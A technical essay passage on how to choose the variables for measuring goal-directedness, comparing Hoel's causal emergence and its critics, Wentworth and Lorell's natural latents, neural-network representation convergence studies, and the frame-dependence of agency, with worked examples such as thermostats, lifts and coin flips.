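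If a thermostat controls a room perfectly, the temperature stays at 20 degrees whatever the weather does. The temperature is then closed but, like the resetting bit, carries no information. The heater carries plenty of information, but in changeable weather it is open, because its past isn't enough to predict when it will switch on. A search for informative closed variables could therefore miss both the temperature and the heater that maintains it.

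## Choosing the scale with the strongest causal dependence

Requiring closure still left nine possible descriptions of a system with only two bits. As a further test, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposes choosing the scale at which a system's present state has the strongest causal influence on its next one. He published the idea with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013, and they called it causal emergence because that scale is sometimes a coarse one.

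### Effective information

To measure this influence, one sets the system to each of its n states equally often and records what happens next. Effective information (EI) is the mutual information between the state one sets and the state that follows:

EI = I(X′; X), with each state of X set with probability 1/n.

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) likens this to a randomized trial. Because the experimenter sets the states, the result depends only on the transition probabilities, not on how often the system visits each state on its own.

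Two things lower effective information. One is noise, where a single state can have several successors. The other is convergence, where several states have the same successor. Hoel measures them separately:

determinism = 1 − H(X′ | X) / log₂ n,

degeneracy = 1 − H(X′) / log₂ n,

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n.

Determinism is 1 when every state has only one possible successor. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) describes degeneracy as several current states converging into one. Degeneracy is 1 when every state leads to the same successor. Hoel calls determinism minus degeneracy effectiveness. It reaches its maximum of 1 only if every state has one possible successor and no two states share a successor.

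When effectiveness is equal, the factor log₂ n makes effective information higher for descriptions with more states. If a light switch and a dimmer with 256 settings both control their bulbs perfectly, both have an effectiveness of 1, but the switch has 1 bit of effective information and the dimmer has 8. A coarse description has fewer states than a fine one, so it can have higher effective information only if its effectiveness is high enough to offset its smaller log₂ n.

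Hoel's simplest example has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to one of those seven at random, with probability 1/7 each. The eighth state always stays where it is. If one sets all eight equally often, all eight successors are equally likely, and H(X′) is 3 bits. Knowing the state leaves log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits of uncertainty in seven cases out of eight and none in the other, so

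EI = 3 − (7/8) × log₂ 7 = 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits.

Merging the first seven states leaves two macrostates, each of which always leads to itself, so effective information is 1 bit. Effectiveness rises from 0.18 to 1, which more than makes up for the fall in log₂ n from 3 to 1. The gain in effective information, 0.46 bits, is the amount of causal emergence.

That amount depends on how finely the observer divides the mixing states. If 999 states mix and one stays put, effective information is only 0.01 bits at the fine scale but still 1 bit for the two macrostates. The best grouping is unchanged, but the gain has more than doubled.

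### Romeo's brain

Hoel applies the theory to agents in his essay *Agent Above, Atom Below*. He argues that agents emerge causally from their physics because relationships between large units, such as neurons, correct for errors among the particles that make them up. In *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, Wolchover (2017) quotes him as saying that the theory is a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real".

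In Hoel's account, purpose arises from a system's interaction with its environment. He imagines examining Romeo's brain in isolation and finding only a few causal paths between its states. Once Romeo acts in the world, his actions change what he senses, which creates paths between brain states that no connection inside the brain provides. This is like wiring a network's outputs back to its inputs. Hoel calls such paths teleological and suggests measuring them by how much the brain's causal structure changes when it is exposed to its environment.

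In the essay's discussion, Hoel adds that actions without a purpose wouldn't really be deterministic or independent of the path taken. This is close to the idea behind the convergence and recovery measures.

### An agent made of 72 logic gates

Albantakis and colleagues (2020) compared scales in a simulated agent whose parts are all known. The agent has two sensors, two motors and a small network between them, built from 72 logic gates in all. It moves left or right and performs its task with 97.7% accuracy. At the coarse scale, each group of gates is treated as a single element, and the observer sees only the state of the group's output gate. Three of these elements, A, B and C, lie between the sensors and the motors and together contain 43 of the gates.

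The study used integrated information, a measure from Tononi's theory of consciousness, in place of effective information. The calculation starts with what the elements, alone and in combination, specify about the system's previous and next states. The next step is to cut one part's influence on the rest of the system and measure how much these specifications change. Integrated information is the smallest change that any such cut produces. It is zero if some cut changes nothing, because the system then isn't a single whole.

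The 43 gates scored 0.032 and the three coarse elements scored 0.213, almost seven times as much. At both scales, the least damaging cut was to the same single connection inside B. This cut affected only the two connected gates at the fine scale, but at the coarse scale it also changed how A and C constrain B. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that the coarse system is more autonomous than the set of gates it consists of.

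The coarse scale also explained the agent's actions better. To move left, the agent has to turn one motor on and leave the other off. At the level of gates, each motor's state had its own cause, but nothing explained why the two occurred together. At the coarse level, the combination had its own cause, with a strength of 0.35 bits.

The sensors and motors fall outside the agent's causal border, so they are technically part of the environment. The sensors only send signals to the network and the motors only receive them, and any system with such a one-way connection has zero integrated information. This is awkward for a theory of goals, since a torpedo can't chase anything without its sonar and rudder. Hoel does the reverse with Romeo, whose causal structure extends into the world. If the boundary also enclosed the environment, the motors would influence the sensors through the environment,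 and the one-way argument would no longer exclude them.

A network with no internal loops also scores zero, however well it performs, so a score of zero doesn't rule out goal-directed behaviour. Some of the agents in Albantakis's later comparison would score zero for this reason.

The study also doesn't show that the three coarse elements are the best description. The standard software can't compute integrated information exhaustively for 43 gates, which have about 9 trillion joint states, so Albantakis and colleagues used the network's modular structure to find the least damaging cut. They acknowledge that a smaller set of gates, or a scale between the gates and the coarse elements, might score higher than either description.

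### Where the extra half bit comes from

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objects that causal emergence is produced by a change of weights. At the fine scale, each of the eight states has probability 1/8. At the coarse scale, each of the two macrostates has probability 1/2, so the seven mixing states get 1/14 each and the eighth gets 1/2. With those weights, the fine scale gives

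H(X′) = 7 × (1/14) × log₂ 14 + (1/2) × log₂ 2 = 2.40 bits,

H(X′ | X) = (1/2) × log₂ 7 = 1.40 bits,

and the difference is 1 bit, exactly as at the coarse scale. The reverse also works. If the macrostates get the probabilities 7/8 and 1/8 that follow from weighting the fine states equally, the coarse scale gives 0.54 bits.

| Weights | Eight states | Two macrostates |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for the eight states | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
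| Equal for the two macrostates | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Neither row shows any gain. Hoel compares the top left with the bottom right. Aaronson points out that anyone who knows the microstate can work out the macrostate, so with matching weights the microstate always predicts the future at least as well as the macrostate does.

Hoel accepts that the weights change and regards this as the point of the theory. He compares a system to a noisy communication channel, whose capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve. Suppose that three states mix and a fourth stays put. A sender who uses all four as separate symbols tries to send 2 bits per step, but only 0.81 get through. Treating the three mixing states as one symbol lets the sender transmit 1 bit per step without errors. For Hoel, a macrostate is an error-correcting code, and a good choice of scale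 uses more of the system's capacity.

Hoel sent Aaronson a five-page reply, but Aaronson stood by his criticism. In *A Primer on Causal Emergence*, Hoel attributes the criticism to a misunderstanding.

The channel argument does show that the 1 bit is a real property of the system. But the fine description has the same capacity, because a sender who can set all four states can use them as two symbols. The coarse scale is a convenient way to find good inputs, which seems more modest than having more causal power.

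A capacity also describes what a sender could transmit by setting the system's states with ideal probabilities. Eberhardt and Lee (2022) point out in *Causal Emergence* that whether anything actually sets the states with those probabilities is an empirical question. Hoel answers that nature may intervene on a system with statistical regularities of its own. This is possible, but one would have to check it for each system.

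*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) still uses this convention, giving every macrostate the same weight and dividing that weight equally among its microstates. An observer who changes the grouping therefore usually changes the probability distribution over microstates too, which is another of the five choices in a description.

### Groups that hide a difference

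Eberhardt and Lee's main objection is that effective information can favour merging states with different effects. Their example is total cholesterol, which combines two kinds of lipid. If these have opposite effects on heart disease, the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which kind went up.

A small made-up system shows how the problem arises. At each step, a resting animal rests again with probability 0.7 or hunts with probability 0.3. A hunting animal rests with probability 0.4, keeps hunting with probability 0.4, or dies with probability 0.2. A dead animal stays dead. Merging resting and hunting into "alive" raises effective information from 0.75 bits to 0.76 bits, the highest of any grouping. But the merged description gives every living animal a 10% chance of dying at the next step, which is the average of 0% for a resting animal and 20% for a hunting one.

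The average then becomes inaccurate over time. Over two steps, the coarse description gives a 19% chance of death. If the animal is equally likely to start out resting or hunting, the true chance is 17%. It is lower because survivors of the first step are more likely to be resting than hunting.

Eberhardt and Lee show that the choice of grouping can also depend on the timescale. In one of their three-state systems, maximizing effective information over one step merges two of the states, while maximizing it over two steps merges none. Two researchers who sample the same system at different rates could get different variables. Eberhardt and Lee also suspect that two groupings can tie for the maximum when neither is a coarser version of the other.

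The macrostate "alive" isn't closed, so maximizing effective information and requiring closure can disagree.

### Causal Emergence 2.0

In the post *Now published*, Hoel announces a new version of the theory and admits that the original mathematics had "holes and flaws". *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) sets out the new version in full, starting from two properties of a cause. A cause is sufficient to the extent that the effect follows when the cause occurs, and necessary to the extent that the effect doesn't follow when the cause is absent. The corresponding properties of a whole system are determinism and low degeneracy. A scale's score can be its average sufficiency plus its average necessity minus 1, or its determinism minus its degeneracy, and neither score includes the factor log₂ n from the original version.

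Hoel now also rejects groupings that misrepresent the fine system. He starts a random walker at every state, follows it for five steps at both scales, and discards the grouping if there is any mismatch. The "alive" macrostate fails this test at the first step.

Merging the seven mixing states of the eight-state chain raises the new score, determinism minus degeneracy, from 0.18 to 1. This score can also rise when effective information does not. Suppose that eight states form two blocks of four, and the system moves at random within whichever block it is in. Effective information is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two blocks, so it shows no emergence, but the new score rises from 0.33 to 1.

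Aaronson's objection doesn't apply here, because weighting the eight states equally also weights the two blocks equally. But the information about the future is 1 bit at both scales. The score rises only because its denominator falls from 3 bits at the fine scale to 1 bit at the coarse scale. A higher score therefore seems to reflect the same prediction made with fewer distinctions. Hoel, however, rejects the idea that macroscales are merely useful compressions. He holds that the block is necessary for what follows but that no single state in it is, because any of the other three could have led to the same result.

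The choice of causal measure may matter less than it appears. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2022) examined more than a dozen measures in a simple model, and all of them showed causal emergence when transitions were uncertain enough. Effective information was the most conservative of these measures.

Hoel's new theory measures how much each step adds to the score along a path of increasingly coarse groupings, and no longer selects a single scale as the right one. Hoel defines a system's "emergent complexity" as the entropy of the steps' shares of the total gain, so it is higher when the gains are spread more evenly along the path. In two otherwise similar eight-state systems, emergent complexity was 2.07 bits for the one with structure at intermediate scales and 1.67 bits for the one without.

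An observer who needs a single description can take the scale with the highest score and, if several tie, the one that merges the least. The search is long because even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and the observer must also choose a path through the scales. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend the analysis from one path to all scales and find that usually only a small subset of them contributes.

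### Scoring reversibility

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD*, avoid the search over groupings. They work with the singular values of the table of transition probabilities, which are numbers that show how strongly the table stretches or shrinks different directions. For n states there are n singular values, σ₁ to σₙ, and the simplest form of the measure is their sum:

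Γ = σ₁ + σ₂ + ... + σₙ.

The sum reaches its maximum, n, only if every state leads with certainty to a successor that no other state shares, so that one could run the system backwards. Effective information reaches its maximum under the same condition. Zhang and colleagues measure emergence by comparing the average of the singular values that are clearly above zero with the average of all n.

The eight-state chain has two singular values of 1 and six of 0. The average is 1 over the two nonzero values and 0.25 over all eight, a gain of 0.75. The calculation requires someone to choose a list of microstates, but not a way to group them.

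Aaronson made his objection with a slightly different system, in which the first seven states all lead to state 1 and the eighth stays put. Its effective information is 0.54 bits, the same as for Hoel's chain, even though nothing in Aaronson's system is random. Reversibility distinguishes the two. Aaronson's system has singular values of 2.65 and 1, for an average of 0.46 over all eight and a gain of 1.37. But Hoel's adaptation of the method drops the largest singular value, because it is at least 1 for every Markov chain, and the two systems then tie again. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* cautions that effective information and reversibility address different questions.

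### Convergence costs effective information

All these versions give a perfect score to a description in which each state leads to a different successor. A finite system of that kind cannot enter an attractor from outside, so these versions conflict with measures of goal-directedness based on attractors. The conflict is an inference from the definitions, and neither Hoel nor his critics present it as a result.

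Hoel calls high degeneracy "a mark of attractor dynamics" and notes that if every state leads to the same successor, the current state makes no difference to the future. *Emergence via Phase Transitions* (2026) similarly notes that a mechanism that maps every input to the same constant has a unique fixed point and no causal power.

The trade-off is exact. If all n states are equally likely at the start, their entropy is log₂ n, and after one step it is H(X′). The fall in entropy, which is the convergence score, is therefore degeneracy multiplied by log₂ n. Substituting this into the formula for effective information gives

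log₂ n = EI + fall in entropy + noise,

where noise is H(X′ | X). With the number of states and the noise held fixed, each extra bit of convergence removes one bit of effective information. Five rules on eight states illustrate this.

| Rule | EI | Fall in entropy | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1, and go from 7 back to 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Halve the number and drop any remainder | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Seven states lead to one of them, the eighth stays put | 0.54 | 2.46 | 0 |
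| Seven states mix, the eighth stays put | 0.54 | 0 | 2.46 |
| Every state leads to the same one | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Hoel could reply that his rule is meant to compare descriptions of one system, not to rank different systems. A convergent system might have low effective information and still keep its attractor in the description that scores best. This happens with the halving rule. Only four of the eight numbers can follow a step, so no grouping can have more than 2 bits of effective information, and only the description that keeps all eight numbers separate reaches 2 bits. An observer who follows Hoel's rule therefore uses that description and sees the numbers converge on 0.

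In Aaronson's system, though, merging states to raise effective information removes the attractor. With eight separate states, state 1 attracts the other six in its group, and the system returns to 1 if someone moves it to 5. Merging those seven states raises effective information from 0.54 bits to 1 bit. The system then has two macrostates and never moves between them, so its entropy at this scale doesn't fall, and the move from 1 to 5 doesn't appear.

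The same thing happens in two of Hoel's examples. One is a noiseless network of six AND gates, where the best grouping raises effective information from 2.43 bits to 3 by reducing degeneracy from 0.59 to 0. In the other, six of the eight states lead to any of the eight at random, and each of the other two leads only to itself. The system always ends in one of those two, after four steps on average if it starts among the six. Hoel raises effective information from 0.63 bits to 1 by leaving the six states out of the model, which keeps both attractors but removes the basin they share.

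When every state moves to a single target in one step, the rule gives no basis for choosing a scale. Under any grouping, every macrostate leads to the one that contains the target, so effective information is 0 bits.

Longer timescales make the conflict worse. The halving rule has 2 bits of effective information over one step but 0 bits over three, because by then every number has reached 0. An observer who chose the timescale by maximizing effective information would therefore choose one too short for all the numbers to reach 0.

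Hoel accepts that a fully reversible system, taken as a whole, can't show causal emergence. In a finite reversible system with n states, the finest description already has the maximum of log₂ n bits, so the rule selects the microstates, whose dynamics have no attractors. In the 2025 paper, he answers that this would apply only to a closed model of the entire universe, with nobody outside to intervene on it. The answer is fair, but it means someone has to separate a system from its environment before searching for a scale.

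### Finding basins

Causal emergence could still help identify basins of attraction. In Aaronson's system, the two macrostates it selects are the basins of states 1 and 8. Grouping states by destination maximizes effective information whenever every state moves in one step to one of k fixed states. The next state can then take only k values, so no description has more than log₂ k bits of effective information, and this grouping always reaches that limit. If convergence is slower, the observer needs a time step long enough for the system to reach one of these states.

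In a simple example, a lift serves eight floors and reaches the floor on its lit button in one step. The button stays lit, and the system has 64 states, one for each pair of lit button and floor. Effective information is 3 bits for both the full description and the button alone, so the original rule of maximising effective information doesn't separate them. The measure in Causal Emergence 2.0 is 1 for the button alone and 0.5 for the full description, so it selects the button, which holds the lift's destination. But a description without the floor doesn't show the lift moving. Recording only the floor gives 0 bits, because the next floor depends only on the button.

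Choosing the scale with the highest degeneracy instead doesn't solve the problem. As with the wandering token, a large group can seem to attract the system just because of its size. If each of eight states leads to any of the eight with equal probability, degeneracy is 0, but merging seven of them into one raises it to 0.46.

A more promising method is to find the groups with Causal Emergence 2.0 and then measure convergence inside each group with the finer description. For the lift, this gives 3 bits for each button, because the lift goes from any of eight floors to one. However, Causal Emergence 2.0 doesn't determine how fine the second description should be. Adding ten dummy bits that reset at every step would leave the selected groups unchanged but raise the convergence inside each from 3 bits to 13.

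## Choosing variables by natural abstraction

The lift's ten dummy bits make no difference to anyone waiting on another floor. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposes that good variables are those that make a difference elsewhere, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* introduces a project to test it and divides it into three claims: that for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information relevant far away; that people use these summaries as their everyday concepts; and that a wide variety of other minds and machines will learn roughly the same ones.

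A gear contains a vast number of vibrating atoms, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only its rotation angle. In a box of gas, every collision amplifies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities. Soon the only useful information left is the energy, the number of molecules and the volume, which collisions don't change. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth argues that this is a property of the gas, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all use the same three numbers. If the same holds for agents and machines, observers could measure goal-directedness without having to choose the variables themselves.

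### Two conditions

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make the idea precise. They divide a system into parts X₁ to Xₙ and look for a latent variable Λ, which a model uses to explain the parts. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, ..., Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × ... × P(Xₙ | Λ),

redundancy: H(Λ | Xⱼ) = 0 for every part j.

Mediation means that the parts are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they share. Redundancy means that one can recover Λ from any single part. The discussion under an earlier post, *natural latents the math*, also covers a weaker form of redundancy, in which one can recover Λ when any one part is missing. With two parts, the two forms are the same.

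The state of the thermostat that switches two heaters on and off together is an exact natural latent. Either heater reveals that state, and given it, the heaters share 0 bits. Exact natural latents are rare because they require some feature of one part to always match some feature of the other. A sensor and a heater that match nine times in ten share 0.53 bits, but they have no exact natural latent because every combination of their states is possible. If Λ is the sensor's reading, the heater leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. If Λ is a constant, it leaves all 0.53 shared bits unexplained.

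Coin flips illustrate the trade-off between the two conditions. Suppose a coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips the coin in two batches of 1,000, and each batch is one part. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy fails because a single batch reveals the bias only to within a percentage point or two. Recording the bias more coarsely improves redundancy but weakens mediation, because the coarser value explains less of what the batches share. The table gives approximate figures in bits, calculated by hand with a normal approximation.

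| Record of the bias | Information the batches still share | Uncertainty about the record after one batch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 0 |
| Above or below 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.04 |
| Ten equal ranges | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| A hundred equal ranges | Almost 0 | 2.3 |
| Exact value | 0 | Infinite |

Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die, a very similar case, as an approximate natural latent. For the coin, that is reasonable if errors of about a bit are acceptable, but no row is close to zero in both columns.

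The result also depends on the size of the parts. A part made of one flip leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether the bias is above 0.5, compared with 0.04 bits for a part made of 1,000 flips.

### Translating between two models

The main theorem concerns two observers, Alice and Bob, whose models may contain quite different latent variables. It assumes that they divide the system into the same two parts, make the same predictions about those parts, and each use a latent that satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice's latent is natural if and only if anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out hers, whatever latent Bob uses.

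A natural latent is enough because Alice can work out her latent from either part. Given Bob's latent, the two parts are independent, so her two answers are also independent. But her answers are always equal, and a variable is independent of itself only if it is constant. Her latent is therefore constant given Bob's, which means that his determines hers. Conversely, Bob could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is determined by whichever latent Bob uses, it must be recoverable from either part alone.

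If the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up. With Λ for Bob's latent and Λ′ for Alice's,

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

*stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* also proves the first half of the theorem with information theory. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Bob knows the coin's exact bias, and Alice records only whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about her record. The other two errors are zero, so knowing the bias leaves at most 0.058 bits. The true figure is about 0.04 bits, and Wentworth and Lorell's own formula gives a bound of 0.12 bits because it counts the larger redundancy error twice.

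Their bound grows with the number of parts when there are more than two, so they recommend grouping many observations into a few large batches. Errors of this size hardly matter for a gas but would matter in the four-state system, where observers disagreed over 0.03 bits.

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but the translation may be infeasible to compute. Critics of the hypothesis point to functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stores the output of such a function, he has all the information about the input but can't use it in practice. *The Plan* acknowledges that natural latents are much less helpful for deciding how to represent information than for deciding which information matters.

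Unlike closure and effective information, the theorem guarantees that two latents natural for the same parts and probabilities determine each other, so they group the system's states in the same way. Any entropy score is therefore the same for both. Scores that use distances can still differ. For example, x and x³ determine each other but give different values of basin stability.

### A padded lift

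One could build a measure of goal-directedness on Wentworth and Lorell's definition of natural latents by looking for attractors and recovery only in those latents. They don't propose such a measure.

Suppose every floor has a display that shows where the lift is and which button is lit. If we take two of the displays as the parts, the natural latent is the lift's floor together with its lit button. The score for each button is then 3 bits, as it was before the padding. The dummy bits that had raised it to 13 drop out because the displays don't show them. Hidden bits that copy the lift's position, a kind of padding that an earlier repair couldn't handle, also drop out. But if a maintenance panel on each floor shows the ten dummy bits, they become part of the latent and the score is 13 again.

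The rule also excludes contrived groupings. In the system with one resetting bit and one flipping bit, one closed description dropped the flipping bit once the other bit had reset, and its entropy fell by 1.5 bits. If two displays each show both bits, the natural latent is the pair of bits, whose entropy falls by 1 bit. The contrived grouping fails mediation because, when the resetting bit is 0, it omits the flipping bit, which both displays still show.

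The choice of displays is still open, though. In this table, the first display always shows both bits.

| Second display | Natural latent | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Both bits | Both bits | 1 |
| Resetting bit | Resetting bit | 1 |
| Flipping bit | Flipping bit | 0 |
| Nothing | A constant | 0 |

The parts can also be one system at two different times. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a Markov chain in which one component of the state almost never changes while the rest gets scrambled. The persistent component is an approximate natural latent between the first state and a much later one. For the lift, that component is the lit button, which anyone can read from the starting state or infer from the floor where the lift ends up.

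This identifies the lift's destination but can't show the lift approaching it. A natural latent between two times has the same value at both, so its entropy doesn't fall. *The Plan* makes the related point that information must be approximately conserved to travel far through time or space. Convergence destroys information about where a system started, so a search for information that lasts will miss convergence. An observer has to divide the world by place instead of by time to see the lift move.

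### A house under construction

In Alex Flint's example, a building crew rebuilds a wall that someone removed in the night. In a description that includes every atom, the result is a new state, because the new bricks don't lie exactly where the old ones did.

Natural latents avoid this problem. Suppose two cameras on opposite sides of the site both show which walls are standing. Given that information, a scratch on one side of the house doesn't help predict scratches on the other. The set of standing walls is therefore approximately a natural latent, and it returns to its earlier value when the crew rebuilds the wall.

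The result is less convenient if the parts are the two halves of the house. Suppose each half needs four layers of brick, and an observer is equally likely to arrive at any stage of the work. If the crew raises both halves together, each half shows the height of the other, and this shared height is a natural latent with 2.32 bits. If the crew finishes the left half before starting the right, the halves share 0.59 bits but have no exact natural latent. The right half can be at any height when the left is finished, and the left can be at any height when the right has not been started. The only variable that can be recovered from each half alone is therefore a constant, which cannot account for the 0.59 bits. The exact conditions thus give the observer no variable for measuring progress when the crew builds one half at a time, even though the finished house is the same.

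The blueprint and the finished house also have a natural latent, the design. If the crew is equally likely to receive any of eight designs, the design has 3 bits of entropy, and one can read it from either the blueprint or the house. But if the crew always builds the same house, the latent is constant, even though the crew works just as hard to build the house.

### Who divides the system into parts?

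The theorem assumes that observers have already agreed on the parts. In 2023, critics of the hypothesis used an example with two particles to show how much depends on this assumption. In a numerical version, the particles lie on a line at (4, 2), (2, 4), (−2, −4) or (−4, −2), with equal probability. Either position determines the other, so the positions share 2 bits and the natural latent is the full state. Physicists also describe two particles by their midpoint and separation. Here the midpoint is 3 or −3 and the separation is 2 or −2. These are independent, so the only natural latent is a constant.

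One reply, from the discussion of *natural latents the math*, is that causes act locally, so the world already comes divided into small regions of space and time. An agent's sensors are also in particular places. This is a good reason to prefer positions to midpoints, and observers can relabel the states within each region however they like without changing the latent. But someone still has to decide how large the regions are, which made a great difference for the coin. It is also unclear what the regions would be for a language model's activations or a program's variables, since their locations in memory have little to do with their roles.

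Another contributor to the discussion shows that the variables used to describe each part can matter. In the example, three boxes of doughnuts have the same ratio of big to small, but only the first two have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. Someone suggests separating size from flavour and looking for a latent variable for size alone, but admits that this method could work on any set of objects, even unrelated ones, if one searches for a suitable split.

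Some critics argue that summaries of a system depend on observers' choices even for a gas, the best case for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Positions and velocities are continuous, so counting microstates requires dividing them into cells, and classical physics doesn't determine how large the cells should be. Temperature corresponds to the average kinetic energy of molecules in a gas, but radiation has a temperature and no molecules. These critics conclude that we construct such summaries and do not simply find them in the physics.

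The choice of cells seems fairly harmless here, because changing their size adds the same constant to every entropy, which cancels out when one measures a fall in entropy. The choice of timescale matters more, because energy summarizes the gas only after collisions have scrambled everything else and before much heat has leaked through the walls. The choice of distance also matters, since a gear's rotation is relevant to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy.

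### Rare disturbances

Natural latents also depend on a probability distribution. If Alice knows that a coin is fair, she treats two batches of flips as independent, so her model doesn't need a variable for the bias. Bob, who thinks the coin could have any bias, needs that variable because one batch helps him predict the other. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because Alice and Bob make different predictions.

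This dependence is a particular problem for recovery. Suppose a wall is missing on only one night in a thousand. Whether the wall is standing has an entropy of 0.011 bits, so leaving it out of the latent adds at most 0.011 bits to the mediation error. An observer who tolerates errors of 0.02 bits could leave it out, even though keeping the wall up may be the crew's goal. In general, the better a system protects something, the less that thing varies and the less information a summary loses by ignoring it.

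An experimenter can correct for this by knocking the wall down more often. The experimenter then chooses the probabilities, as in effective information, instead of taking them from the world that the observers share.

### Prediction and steering

A natural latent summarizes what different parts of the world have in common, which need not be anything a system controls. For example, all the rooms of a house get brighter when the sun comes out. Brightness is therefore roughly a natural latent for the rooms, but the house isn't trying to reach any particular brightness.

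*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) finds a related gap between prediction and control. In active inference, a theory of how agents perceive and act, an agent chooses an abstraction by how well it predicts observations. The paper shows that an abstraction that merges two states can score higher than the true one even when the two states have different best actions. This can happen whatever the agent does, and the agent can never detect the mistake from the labels it generates by acting on the abstraction.

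The paper's alternative is to judge an abstraction by how well it predicts the value of actions. This makes sense for designing an agent whose rewards are known, but it is circular for measuring whether an unfamiliar system has a goal, because the observer would need to know what the system values before choosing the variables.

Natural latents don't guarantee predictive closure either. For example, if two blurry cameras show only which half of the row the wandering token is in, "left or right" is their natural latent, but the latent's next value depends on the token's exact position. *The Plan* lists a similar gap among the open problems. Natural latents might identify which variables belong in a system's laws, but they give little information about those laws.

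Some goals concern details that can't be inferred from their surroundings. A builder might want one brick with a child's initials on it to stay behind the plaster, and might put it back whenever someone moves it. No other part of the house reveals where the brick is, so its position isn't part of any natural latent between the brick and the rest of the house, and the rule would miss a clear case of recovery. The observer could include the builder's memory as a part, since it also records where the brick belongs, but would then have to know where to look for the goal before choosing the parts.

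A commenter on *The Plan* adds that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the kind of mind that has them. If so, other observers may not choose the variables that matter most to people.

### What trained networks agree on

Wentworth and Lorell cite similarities between neural networks as evidence that different minds settle on the same concepts. One of their sources is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text.

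*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that network width and depth inflate the usual similarity scores. Wider networks can seem similar even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match is more likely to be a coincidence. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between the two networks' inputs and measured how much similarity remained by chance.

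After this correction, most of the evidence for convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared. The networks' representations still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement between language and image models extends beyond close neighbours. It compared each of 12 language models with each of 17 image models on 1,024 images and their accompanying texts. One test checked whether both models picked the same ten nearest neighbours for each item. The other connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that both models shared. All 204 pairs agreed more than chance on both tests, so the agreement extends beyond close neighbours.

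You et al. then gave less weight to shared neighbours and links whose distances differed. When a 10% difference cut the weight to 0.39, the scores fell to 39% of their original level for neighbours and 35% for links. With a penalty ten times as strict, they fell to 5.8% and 5.5%. The penalty can only lower the scores, so some fall is inevitable. But the tendency of larger models to agree more also weakened as the penalty became stricter, which is better evidence that distances don't converge in the same way.

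These studies give only modest support for using natural latents to measure goals. Neither tested for mediation and redundancy, or followed a system through time. The networks also learned from photographs people took and text people wrote, so they may agree partly because their data are similar.

The difference between neighbours and distances also matters for recovery scores. If two networks represent the same states as similar, both might show that a system has returned close to its earlier state. They could still rank two disturbances differently by size, and so give different values for the smallest disturbance from which the system fails to recover.

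## A thermostat and the claim that agency is relative to a frame

Predictive closure, causal emergence and natural abstraction all leave some choices to the observer. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, a 2025 paper by sixteen reinforcement learning researchers, argues that no method could avoid this, because measuring a system's agency requires a reference frame, a set of prior commitments about what to count. Its main example is a thermostat.

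### Four commitments

The paper uses a common definition of agency, under which a system is an agent if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to pursue that goal.

One could draw a thermostat's boundary around the box on the wall, or include the heater or even the person who set the dial. For a learning program, the boundary could enclose the whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers, and the program's best policy can depend on this choice. The paper grants that drawing a boundary may seem to be just choosing which system to ask about, as Samengo's observer does, so its argument doesn't depend on boundaries alone.

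Whether something is the source of an action depends on which causes the observer includes. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its own fall. The thermostat's signal to the heater seems to start in the thermostat if the observer records only those two devices, but it has an outside cause if the observer also records the room's temperature.

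Anything that produces outputs fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the temperature to 20, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Dismissing such goals requires a standard for what makes a goal meaningful.

Whether a system adapts also depends on the standard for what counts as adaptation. A thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, so it adapts if any change in output counts. It doesn't adapt if only a change of rule counts, because it always follows the same rule.

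A description of a system includes its boundary and causal variables, but not the standards for what counts as a goal or as adaptation. So two observers who record the same variables can still disagree about whether the thermostat has a goal. Even if natural latents turned out to be the right variables for everyone, that would settle only part of the dispute.

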